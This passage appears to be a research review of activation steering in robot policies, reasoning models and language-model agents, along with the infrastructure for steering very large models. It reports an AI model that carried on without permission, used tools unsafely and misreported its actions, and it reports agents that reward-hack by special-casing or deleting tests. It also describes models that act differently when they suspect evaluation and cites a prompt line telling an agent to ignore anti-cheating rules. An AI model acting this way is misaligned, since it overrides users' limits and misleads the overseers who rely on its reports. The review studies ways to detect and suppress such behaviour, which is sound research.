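where $r_{\text{steer}}$ is the current height or speed, $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards finishing the task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training starts from the PID controller's settings. Without that start, task success fell from 75% to 65%.

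The table shows results for steering OpenVLA towards higher speed in two sets of simulated tasks. The LIBERO figures are averages over four groups of ten tasks.

| Steering | LIBERO speed (cm/s) | LIBERO success | BridgeData speed (cm/s) | BridgeData success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 12.3 | 1.9% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 72.5% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
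| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback gives a better balance between steering and task success. This holds on BridgeData, where the learned controller made the arm 26% faster while also completing more tasks. On LIBERO, however, neither controller made the arm noticeably faster or raised its average height. The researchers' preferred measures, which count only movement above a threshold, show the same result. The controllers preserved task success on LIBERO largely because they hardly changed the arm's behaviour.

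The choice of neurons may partly explain the PID controller's lower success rate. Babu and colleagues searched for neurons related to six words, including both "up" and "down", and the PID controller gives all ten neurons the same strength. The learned controller can give them different strengths, but it also trained on each task with a reward for completing it, so its higher success rate may come more from that training than from better steering.

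### Changing how a group of drones flies

The clearest gains come from the policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), eight simulated drones fly to their goals while avoiding pillars and each other. Each drone runs its own copy of a small network that sets the thrust of its four rotors. The paper tests whether editing the network's activations, without retraining it, can make the drones follow set speeds, fly in a square formation or avoid cameras.

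They chose a layer with only 30 activations and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on it. For each behaviour, they then picked the features that correlated most reliably with a related measurement, such as velocity. A small steering policy sets two numbers for each chosen feature at every step, a gain $m$ and an offset $c$, and changes the feature's strength from $z$ to

$$z' = m z + c.$$

With a gain of 3 and an offset of −0.05, a feature at 0.2 rises to 0.55. The decoder turns the edited features back into activations, and the rest of the network calculates the thrusts as usual. After the drone moves, the steering policy receives the new situation. Reinforcement learning trains this policy by rewarding the wanted behaviour and penalising crashes.

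| Behaviour | Measure | Before | After | Drones reaching the goal safely, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following set speeds | Average error (m/s) | 0.322 | 0.085 | 88.8% → 89.9% |
| Flying in a square | Error in the spacing | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.7% → 99.4% |
| Avoiding cameras | Sightings per run | 3,597 | 1,151 | 92.4% → 91.2% |

Each row averages 1,000 layouts. Unlike the LIBERO results, these show large changes in the target behaviour with almost no loss of competence. However, where cameras covered most of the room, some drones stayed out of sight by stopping short of their goals. The steering policy receives information about the cameras, which the original network lacked, and uses it to edit the network's activations.

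Das and colleagues also tried simpler edits for the square formation. A constant push along one SAE feature increased the spacing error to 0.466, and no drone reached its goal safely. When the steering policy could only multiply features by gains, it barely changed the formation, perhaps because multiplying cannot activate a feature that is at zero. When it could only add offsets, the error fell to 0.096, but the share of runs without a collision fell from 99.5% to 76.4%. With both gains and offsets, 98.5% of runs had no collision.

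Fine-tuning the whole network for the formation, with the same reward and amount of practice, left an error of 0.199 and lowered safe arrivals to 89.0%. When the steering policy could edit all 30 activations directly, instead of working through the SAE, only 12.7% of drones arrived safely. Passing the activations through the SAE without edits made almost no difference to the flight.

The researchers expect the method to work on other robots but have not tried it on a vision-language-action model (VLA). Their network performs one task and the layer they edit is tiny, so finding useful features in it is much easier than in a model with billions of parameters.

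### Finding what to edit in a robot's rollouts

A neuron's list of words can be a poor guide to what it does in a robot, because the robot's output isn't words. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead use events in the robot's runs to find features. A program finds the points where the gripper's path bends and groups those with similar images, positions and timing. The groups correspond to events such as grasping or releasing a bowl. The program then ranks SAE features by how sharply their activity changes around these events.

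Testing a feature requires care, since the SAE's copy of the activations is imperfect. In OpenVLA, replacing the activations at the last layer with that copy reduced task success from 68% to 34.8%, and doing so at earlier layers left almost no successes. Jin and colleagues therefore add only the difference that an edit makes,

$$h' = h + D(z') - D(z),$$

where $h$ is the original activation vector, $D$ is the decoder, and $z$ and $z'$ are the features before and after the edit. Anything the SAE failed to capture stays in place.

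Setting selected features to zero, one at a time, reduced OpenVLA's average success to 48.8% for features tied to events, compared with 63.8% for features that were simply active near events and 68.7% for random ones. In the action expert of π0.5, zeroing any high-ranked feature usually stopped the robot from completing any task, while the same edit in the model's vision-language part had almost no effect. Zeroing a feature did about as much harm on other tasks as on the task it came from.

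Gentler edits gave more useful results. Multiplying one feature's activity by 1.5 made a simulated arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, and the arm succeeded in all 30 trials. On another task, editing a different feature added 7.2 cm, and the arm succeeded in all 20 trials. But the first feature came from the random comparison group. The ranking finds features that matter for the task, but there is little evidence so far that it finds the ones that change a chosen part of the movement.

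Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give features names such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". They accept a name only if it is right at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and they recheck this on new runs. In one simulated failure, the gripper closed without grasping a bowl. "Closing next" was active but "near the bowl" was not, so the method attributed the failure to a decision to close the gripper too early. A user who wants to correct the mistake can then examine that decision.

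To test whether the policy acts through these features, the researchers held them at a high value. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features, raising the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the effect was reversed. Amplifying the feature for positive x movement lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Supervised probes gave the same reversal, so a user can't tell from a feature's name, even an accurate one, whether to strengthen or weaken it.

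The same features can also be used to detect failures. In simulated tasks with π0.5, a monitor that used only named features caught 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On a real robot arm, the main version of the monitor did not clearly beat chance, partly because the operator cut off failing attempts after about two seconds. Explaining failures was harder than detecting them. For OpenVLA, the written diagnosis had the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

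A warning also has to come early enough to act on. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) restarted simulated OpenVLA runs from saved moments to find the point after which the robot almost never recovered. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures before this point but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm reduced false alarms to 14% but caught only 33% of failures in time.

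Rogers and colleagues also found a feature that was strongest in runs where the gripper stayed almost still beside a coffee pot. Of the 30 runs where it was strongest, 29 failed. The feature is therefore a candidate for an edit, but it could merely reflect that the arm is stuck, and they did not test whether suppressing it helps. *RoboIRS* (2026) derives the intervention itself from successful and failed runs, with the aim of restoring a robot's performance when conditions change.

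### Hardware tests and the work for each new behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, where a bad edit costs nothing.

| Steering study | Simulated tests | Steered movements on hardware | Work needed for a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | 10 tasks | One task on one arm | Choose words and a strength |
| Babu and colleagues | 40 LIBERO tasks, plus BridgeData | None | Set a measurable target, or train a controller for each task |
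| Das and colleagues | 3 behaviours of one policy | One behaviour on four drones | Write a reward, choose features and train a steering policy |
| Jin and colleagues | 40 tasks, with changes in lift on 2 | One task on one arm | Test features and strengths in repeated runs |

The drone test shows that the method can run on very small computers. Each drone ran the network, the SAE and the steering policy on board and updated its edits 100 times a second. Das and colleagues show example flights in which the group stayed together around an obstacle, but they don't report a success rate for the real drones. They also give no formal guarantee of safety.

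Jin and colleagues limited the strength of their edits on a real robot arm because strong edits could cause large, sudden movements near people. The arm was told to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing a feature late in the action expert left the gripper farther from the correct chips, but the researchers could not reliably make it approach a colour they chose.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes a larger real-world test, with over 40 trials in eight places. The vector came from simulation and made a navigation model write out its reasoning more often. An operator switched it on only after the robot had taken a wrong turn or got stuck, and the researchers report a significant improvement in success. Steering was never used on runs that were going well, so the test doesn't measure whether it would harm them. The procedure also requires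 a person to notice each failure.

The more successful controllers require the most preparation. Babu and colleagues train a separate controller for each task, so a robot with ten tasks and two adjustable behaviours would need 20 controllers. Das and colleagues need only one steering policy for each behaviour, but someone has to write its reward and provide a simulator in which the robots can crash safely. A homeowner with a parcel robot could do neither, but a manufacturer could train a few such controllers and offer them as settings.

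*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) describes a way for users to guide a robot's movements directly, without extra training or a search for features. The program feeds simple user inputs into the tokens that represent the movements, and the model continues from there with its usual skill. Chan and Kao suggest that this could help people with limited physical control. Like Li and colleagues' keyboard commands, the method relies on the user to know when to step in.

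## Can a language-model agent be steered through a long task?

A language-model agent may work on a single request for hours, and steering has to keep working throughout. Reinforcement learning prepares models for such tasks by rewarding results. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five smaller models that had learned from R1 how to reason with five ordinary ones. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per task, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models. A larger share of their sentences expressed doubt, tested examples or backtracked, which means dropping one approach and trying another.

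The same kind of training can teach an agent when to call a tool and how to keep going after a setback. It can also teach reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test so that all the remaining tests pass.

Useful persistence can be hard to separate from harmful persistence. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. But the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Digital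 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to balance this ability with safety.

This kind of overstepping would be worth isolating, because a user would want to remove it without losing the agent's persistence. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and continue refining the model. The press reports don't mention any attempt to edit the model's activations or weights.

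### Why one vector may not be enough

An agent that exceeds its authority may notice that it lacks permission, think of a workaround, try it, and then leave it out of its report. These moments may be separated by hundreds of other steps. Their activations may have little in common, so a steering vector averaged over all of them may fit none of them well.

The average also includes whatever tends to accompany the behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) calculated one direction from sentences in which a model chose to cheat and another from sentences in which it refused. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, even though they represent opposite choices. Both kinds of sentence usually come just before the model stops reasoning and acts, so both directions probably contain something like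 "about to act".

Some methods try to identify which moments in a run matter most. *REVEAL* (2026) uses the outcomes of whole runs to select events, then calculates steering directions from how the model's responses change at those events. It also describes an earlier method, TACT, which steers the model where it switches from reasoning to acting.

Steering is also more likely to cause side effects in long runs. If it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of derailing the agent at each token, it would derail about 55% of 80,000-token runs.

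### Steering DeepSeek R1

R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than most models that outside researchers have steered. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), a report by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the company's own work on steering R1. It gives early observations and examples, not a systematic test.

Goodfire trained two SAEs on R1's activations, one using a custom set of reasoning data and the other using OpenR1-Math, a large dataset of mathematical reasoning. Some of the features matched reasoning habits, such as backtracking. Goodfire published both SAEs. Since few independent researchers can run R1, it also published the texts that activate each feature most.

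Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of a model's response, but this failed with R1. Steering worked only after the model had written its usual opening, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that the model treats them as part of the prompt.

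The activations offer some support for this. Language models usually have attention sinks, tokens with far higher activations than normal, at the start of a response. In R1, Goodfire also found them towards the end of the opening phrase, as if the response proper began there. Goodfire does not report the more direct test of making R1 answer without the phrase and steering it from the first token.

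R1 also reacted unusually to strong steering. When Goodfire amplifies a feature for dogs in an ordinary model, the text becomes more and more about dogs until it stops making sense. With some features in R1, the steered behaviour appeared at moderate strengths, but the model returned to its original behaviour at higher strengths and became incoherent only at still higher ones. For example, a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life, but only at some of the strengths tried.

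Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly recognises when its activations are too disturbed, then stops and corrects itself. Training may have encouraged this, since reasoning models often drop an approach that isn't working. A simpler explanation is that R1's later layers respond to a feature only within a certain range of strengths. The examples are short answers to single questions and don't show which explanation is right. If Goodfire is right, an agent might also counteract an edit meant to suppress dishonesty.

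### Backtracking and the length of reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on three models distilled from R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's abilities.

The researchers collected 500 chains of reasoning, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed backtracking, doubt or the testing of examples. They calculated the vector for backtracking by subtracting the overall average activation from the average in backtracking passages. They included the token just before each passage because the activation there may already lead the model to backtrack. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased the three behaviours and subtracting them reduced them. The researchers measured the share of tokens that showed each behaviour, which doesn't establish whether the answers stayed correct.

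Reinforcement learning may build such habits from representations the model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), a vector calculated from the base model triggered backtracking in the version finetuned to reason. The vector did more than raise the probability of words associated with backtracking. This suggests that an SAE or vector from an earlier version of a model may still work on a later one, though the result covers only one habit.

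Users might also want an agent to think for less time, but steering has done poorly at this. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows results on mathematics problems for two of the models, using whichever steering method shortened each model's reasoning most.

| Model and method | Change in reasoning length | Correct answers |
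|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | None | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt | −41.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, contrastive activation addition | −3.2% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | None | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe direction | −22.8% | 33.8% |

Steering barely shortened Qwen's reasoning. It had a substantial effect on Llama's, but at the cost of a third of the correct answers.

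*The Halt Vector* (2026) trains adapters to reproduce the effect of a steering vector that shortens reasoning. Some adapters were trained to match the full steered activations, and others to match only the movement along the vector. The latter disturbed other directions more, and adapters that disturbed them more also did more damage to the model's behaviour. A developer who wants to make a tested vector permanent should therefore train the adapter to match the full steered activations.

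### Changing the decision to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model decides to call a tool during its reasoning, or decides beforehand and then reasons mostly to justify the decision. They trained probes on activations from two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, taken just before the first token of reasoning. Given one case that would end in a tool call and one that wouldn't, the best probes could tell which was which more than 90% of the time.

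The researchers then used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering vector and applied it to the prompt and to every token of the response. The table shows how many decisions out of 100 changed at the highest strength tested.

| Model | Test | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
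| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector for an unrelated choice, between true and false, changed no decisions at all.

Qwen was easier to steer when it reasoned, although reasoning might be expected to help a model detect that something is wrong. With reasoning turned off, the same vector suppressed 18 tool calls on When2Call and induced 29. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool was a volume control. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music. The steered model identified the same problem but treated the volume control as if it could play the song and set the volume to 100.

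Such justifications were common. Two other language models classified how steering had changed the reasoning, and they agreed on 58 When2Call cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts, settings or wishes, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

Steering did not change every decision. When it failed to stop Qwen from calling the tool on When2Call, Qwen's reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average. The experiment doesn't show how much the reasoning strengthened or weakened the steering effect, because a longer response also gave the vector more tokens to act on. Each test also covered only one decision, not a long task.

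### Reward hacking over as many as 120 turns

Meek and colleagues steered a Qwen3.5-27B agent through much longer runs, which had up to 120 turns and averaged about 80,000 tokens. The agent worked on programming problems from ImpossibleBench, where some of the tests are deliberately wrong. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by writing special answers for the faulty tests. The original problems, with correct tests, show whether it can still program.

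The main vector $u$ came from 24 rollouts. It points from refusing to cheat towards cheating, so the researchers subtracted it at every token of reasoning. They also tried activation capping, which acts only when the activations $h$ point too far towards cheating. With $u$ scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h' = h - \max(0,\; u \cdot h - \tau)\,u,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest value allowed. If $\tau = 0$, activations with $u \cdot h = 3$ move back by 3, and activations with $u \cdot h = -2$ stay as they are.

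The researchers trained another vector to make sentences such as "I should not hack the tests" more likely and the model's own cheating sentences less likely. For comparison, they tried a prompt containing principles against reward hacking.

| Method | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written principles | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
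| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Subtracting $u$ at strength 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Adding the trained vector at strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 rollouts, two for each of 30 tasks. The differences in solved problems are small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in cheating is clear. The 90% confidence interval for the cheating rate was 18 to 37% without steering and 0 to 4% with the methods that eliminated cheating.

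A constant push worked at least as well as capping here, with no clear loss of programming ability, even though capping is supposed to be safer in long runs because it leaves most tokens alone. Part of the effect may come from the agent giving up sooner, because subtracting $u$ also moves the model towards finishing its turn. Giving up is right when a problem is impossible, and the agent still solved the ordinary problems about as often as before, so it can't have given up on many of those.

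The written principles worked almost as well as steering. Meek and colleagues argue that steering is more robust, and they show that the principles lost most of their benefit when the task included a sentence telling the agent to ignore any such rules. But they did not give that sentence to a steered agent, so they lack the comparison needed to support their claim.

The vectors also affected tasks other than programming. On a set of non-coding tasks, subtracting $u$ reduced reward hacking from 42% to 28%, after the researchers chose a new strength. A vector trained for these tasks reduced it to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. Adding $u$ while the model wrote short stories made the characters lie more, and subtracting it made them lie somewhat less. A developer might therefore welcome a vector that covers dishonesty in general, but it might hinder someone using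 the same agent to write a thriller in which characters need to lie.

Another way to limit side effects is gated steering, which is applied only when the activations suggest a problem. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) compares constant and gated subtraction of a reward-hacking direction. It describes steering as a way to probe the behaviour, not a complete fix.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested a gate on other agent failures, with 200 new scenarios in each of three repetitions. On a Qwen model, gated steering reduced failures from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. A written instruction made results worse, and two control directions behind the same gate had no effect. On a Gemma model, a control direction based on writing style scored 89% on the study's main measure, compared with 63% for the direction based on the failing behaviour. In that model, disturbing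 the agent at the right moment may have mattered more than the direction of steering.

### Steering in system cards

Developers publish system cards, reports on how they tested a new model. In the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features among the tools it used to investigate the model's behaviour. It also used steering to address the concern that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

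Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated and repeated its automated audits. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Results on other evaluations changed little.

This could mean that the model is more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation, that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, both in tests and in real use. If so, the steering removed a useful skill. Mowshowitz thinks this should be fairly easy to check. He also notes that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. A developer who looked only at the text would overestimate how much awareness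 the steering had removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview revisits the inhibition of these representations. It also examines the representations behind destructive actions, which are closer to the overstepping in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Do the effects last?

If a steered agent writes down an invented reason or changes a file, it may rely on that later, even after the steering stops. The effect of early steering can therefore grow. Later reasoning can also correct it, or it may matter less as new information arrives.

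Cai and colleagues tested what happens after a model's first decision. The model had to call a tool, ask for missing information or recognise that none of its tools was suitable. In the last two cases, it then received what was missing and had to make the right tool call. The best vector raised correct first decisions in Qwen3-8B from 32% to 42%, slightly above the 40.5% achieved by prompting. But most of this gain did not carry over to the follow-up, where the success rate was 16.25%, compared with 24.5% for prompting and 13% for the unchanged model.

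In 600 longer conversations, where each tool call could change the environment, the best vector raised Qwen's success rate from 8.3% to 10.5%, compared with 9.5% for prompting. These models failed most of the conversations with or without steering, so the results may not apply to more capable agents.

Timing is a further difficulty. Cai and colleagues also tried to steer models into ending each answer with "Hope this helps!", but none of the vectors ever worked. Vectors for writing in lower case worked better. Constant steering is better suited to a behaviour needed at every token than to a phrase that belongs only at the end.

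*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) steered an agent with a vector taken from its fourth step, aiming to make the number of steps more consistent between runs. This helped on two of five questions but not on the other three, and it sometimes disrupted the reasoning. The researchers suspect that the steering came too late, because a prompt with the same aim took effect from the third step. An intervention that waits for an event can also miss a run if the event never happens. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) starts steering when the agent receives its first tool result, but in 23 of 100 runs with GPT-OSS-20B the agent never received one.

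One way to handle changing conditions is to keep adjusting the steering. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) does this for TACT, using the agent's activations and feedback from the task, and reports better results on realistic coding tests.

The strongest evidence that an effect can last comes from the reward-hacking experiment. Under several settings, the agent never cheated in 60 rollouts, even though it had up to 120 turns to reason its way back to cheating. However, the steering stayed on throughout, and Meek and colleagues measured only how each rollout ended. The effect could have weakened from turn to turn while staying strong enough to prevent cheating. Switching the steering off halfway through a rollout would show whether the agent stays honest without it.

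## What does it take to run these methods on a trillion parameters?

Meek and colleagues measured their steering on a model with 27 billion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking has nearly 40 times as many, and some behaviours may appear only at that size. The UK AI Security Institute, which publishes the research software *vLLM-Lens*, cites a 2026 study that found awareness of being tested in Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, but not in smaller models.

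Engineers have largely solved the problem of running interpretability tools on models this large. There is much less evidence on whether the tools explain enough of what such a model does, or whether they can reliably change its behaviour.

### Recording activations overnight

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers first run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations it computes, which the SAE then learns from. This step is called activation harvesting. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how the company did it for Kimi K2 Thinking.

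Goodfire recorded the activations of one layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half as many as English Wikipedia contains. After compression, they took up about 33 terabytes, which works out as

$$\frac{33 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{tokens}} = 11{,}000\ \text{bytes per token},$$

or 11 kB. A token of English text is only about four characters long, so the recording is more than 2,000 times the size of the text.

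Saving every layer would take far more space. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, the dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At two bytes per number, one token takes $8{,}192 \times 80 \times 2$ bytes, or 1.3 MB. A single answer of 1,500 tokens takes about 2 GB, which is manageable, but 3 billion tokens would take 3.9 million GB, about 120 times as much as Goodfire stored for Kimi.

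Speed matters as much as space. At 100 tokens per second, 3 billion tokens would take 30 million seconds, or 347 days. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a node, a machine with eight graphics chips (GPUs). At that speed, one node would need about 60 hours and ten nodes would need six, so the whole job used about 480 GPU-hours. The company estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

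Part of this speed comes from recording activations on existing text. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it must generate its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Goodfire therefore prepared the rollouts in advance and had the model process them as prompts. The same approach would work for an agent's saved rollouts, because processing a transcript produces essentially the same activations as generating it did.

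### Keeping track of the tokens

Large models run on inference servers, programs that process many requests at once. Goodfire modified one called SGLang. The techniques that make these servers fast also make it harder to tell which activations belong to which token.

The server joins tokens from different requests into one long batch. If three texts have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, a layer returns 12 rows of activations, and rows 6 to 8 belong to the second text. The server also cuts long prompts into chunks. With chunks of 4,000 tokens, row 500 of the third chunk corresponds to the text's 8,500th token.

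Kimi's weights are also too large for one GPU, so the server splits them across eight. During much of the calculation, each GPU has only part of the result. Goodfire recorded the activations at the end of a layer, just after the GPUs had combined their results and each had a complete copy, so it didn't have to reassemble the parts.

The recordings then have to leave the GPU without slowing the model down. Goodfire's program transfers them asynchronously, so each stage runs at its own pace.

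1. The GPU copies the activations to a reserved part of its own memory and carries on with the model's calculations.
2. The program adds a short note to a queue, recording where the copy is, which texts it contains and how to tell when copying has finished.
3. A separate process moves the finished copy to the computer's main memory.
4. Another process separates the texts, works out each token's position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

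At 14,000 tokens per second and 11 kB per token, each node produces about 154 MB of compressed data every second. If the disk slows down briefly, the node can hold the data in memory while the model keeps running.

### A different change for each user

Harvesting is a one-off job. A product that lets people steer a model has the harder task of applying each user's change while everyone's requests share the same batch. *vLLM-Lens* adds this ability to vLLM, another widely used inference server. It looks up where each request begins and ends, then adds a user's steering vector only to that user's rows. In the example above, the second user's vector would change rows 6 to 8 and leave the other nine unchanged. Every GPU that shares a layer has to apply the vector, because each continues from its own copy of the activations.

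Steering vectors suit this kind of service because they are small. A vector of 8,192 numbers takes 16 kB, so a million users' vectors would fit in about 16 GB. Adapters are larger, but still smaller than a separately edited copy of a trillion-parameter model, which would take about 1,000 GB per user even at one byte per parameter.

The additional arithmetic is also tiny. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Adding a vector at each of its 80 layers takes another 655,360 additions, about 0.0005% more. The measured slowdown is much larger, because the program has to interrupt an optimised calculation to make the change.

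Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured this in *EasySteer* on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used all-zero vectors, so the answers stayed the same length. The table shows the loss in speed for sequences of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Steering | One request at a time | Many requests in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors in all layers | 23.0% | 9.4% |

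The hardware costs the same per hour either way, so a 6.5% loss of speed raises the cost of each token by about 7%. Most of the losses were greater with sequences of up to 128 tokens. At that length, steering with three vectors in all layers reduced speed by 34.4% for one request at a time and 18.9% in a batch, although steering one layer for a single request reduced it by only 10.6%. The percentage loss may be smaller for a larger model, which does more work between interruptions, but Xu and colleagues tested speed only on this small one. Recording activations also slows a server. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* was about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM when it saved the activations of one layer.

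Steering can also add computation when many requests begin with the same instructions. A server can normally process those instructions once and reuse the results. But if each user's steering also acts on the instructions, the results differ between users and the server can't share them.

GPUs write text faster if the server prepares their sequence of operations in advance, as a CUDA graph. Goodfire left this out because it mainly speeds up writing and harvesting only requires reading, but it matters when steering a model that is serving users. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) keep CUDA graphs while steering and describe the resulting slowdown as small. Their software takes the vector, strength and layers from a settings file, and each request can override them. A provider could use it to correct a fault without taking the model out of service. Ko and colleagues still advise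 changing as little as possible, because heavy use of these functions slows the model and uses more memory.

Kimi is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a steering vector, like a weight edit, can change which experts the routers in later layers select. Suppose the two candidates for the last place have scores of 2.0 and 1.9. Lowering the first score by 0.05 leaves the selection unchanged, but lowering it by 0.2 brings in the other expert, which has different weights. A small increase in steering strength can therefore have a sudden effect. *EasySteer* lets researchers record the routers' scores and change them directly. Goodfire does not report whether steering changed which experts Kimi used.

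### How much of the model a dictionary explains

In 2023, Anthropic developed its SAE methods on a network with one layer and 512 neurons. By 2024 it had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained SAEs on a model from the GPT-4 series. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives the scaling law that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found for the reconstruction error:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k).$$

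Here $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when more features can be active. The second term, $B(k)$, is a floor set by the part of the activations that no dictionary can capture with only $k$ active features.

In an invented example, the floor is 0.1, the first term is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.25. Making the dictionary 16 times as large halves the first term, which lowers the total error from 0.3 to 0.2. Another 16-fold increase, to 256 times the original number of features, lowers the error only to 0.15, most of which is the floor.

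OpenAI fitted the law at a single layer of one model. The law describes how error falls as the dictionary grows, but doesn't show how large a dictionary a trillion-parameter model needs.

Newer results from small models suggest that a larger dictionary alone is not enough. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B. They measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE reproduced, and how much worse the model predicted text when using the reconstruction. For attention-layer outputs, the larger dictionary was less stable on the second measure. The researchers suspect that it had split broad features into narrower, less consistent ones.

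One measure can also improve without the other. Allowing more features to be active hardly changed how much variation the SAEs reproduced, but it generally improved the model's predictions. An SAE can therefore reproduce most of the activations and still lose information the model needs. For example, OpenVLA's success rate halved when it ran on reconstructed activations.

Covering a whole model takes a lot of compute even at this scale. He and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but only for the first nine layers of the 8-billion-parameter one. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), training a model of how features connect across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model took 28.6 hours on eight GPUs (229 GPU-hours).

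That training used 1 billion tokens. Goodfire used 3 billion, only three times as many, for a model more than 100 times as large, and calls its work an initial pass. Its post doesn't give the size of Kimi's dictionary, its reconstruction error or the share of features with a clear meaning, so readers can't tell how much of Kimi the dictionary explains.

Goodfire's staff have also found SAEs disappointing for some tasks. In Latent Space's interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Myra Deng said probes trained directly on activations often detected things like harmful intent better than probes trained on SAE features. Her colleague Mark Bissell said probes are often the better choice when someone already knows which behaviour to remove. Probes also need much less data. At 11 kB each, activations from 1,000 examples of a habit in Kimi would take up 11 MB, compared with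 33 million MB for Goodfire's harvest.

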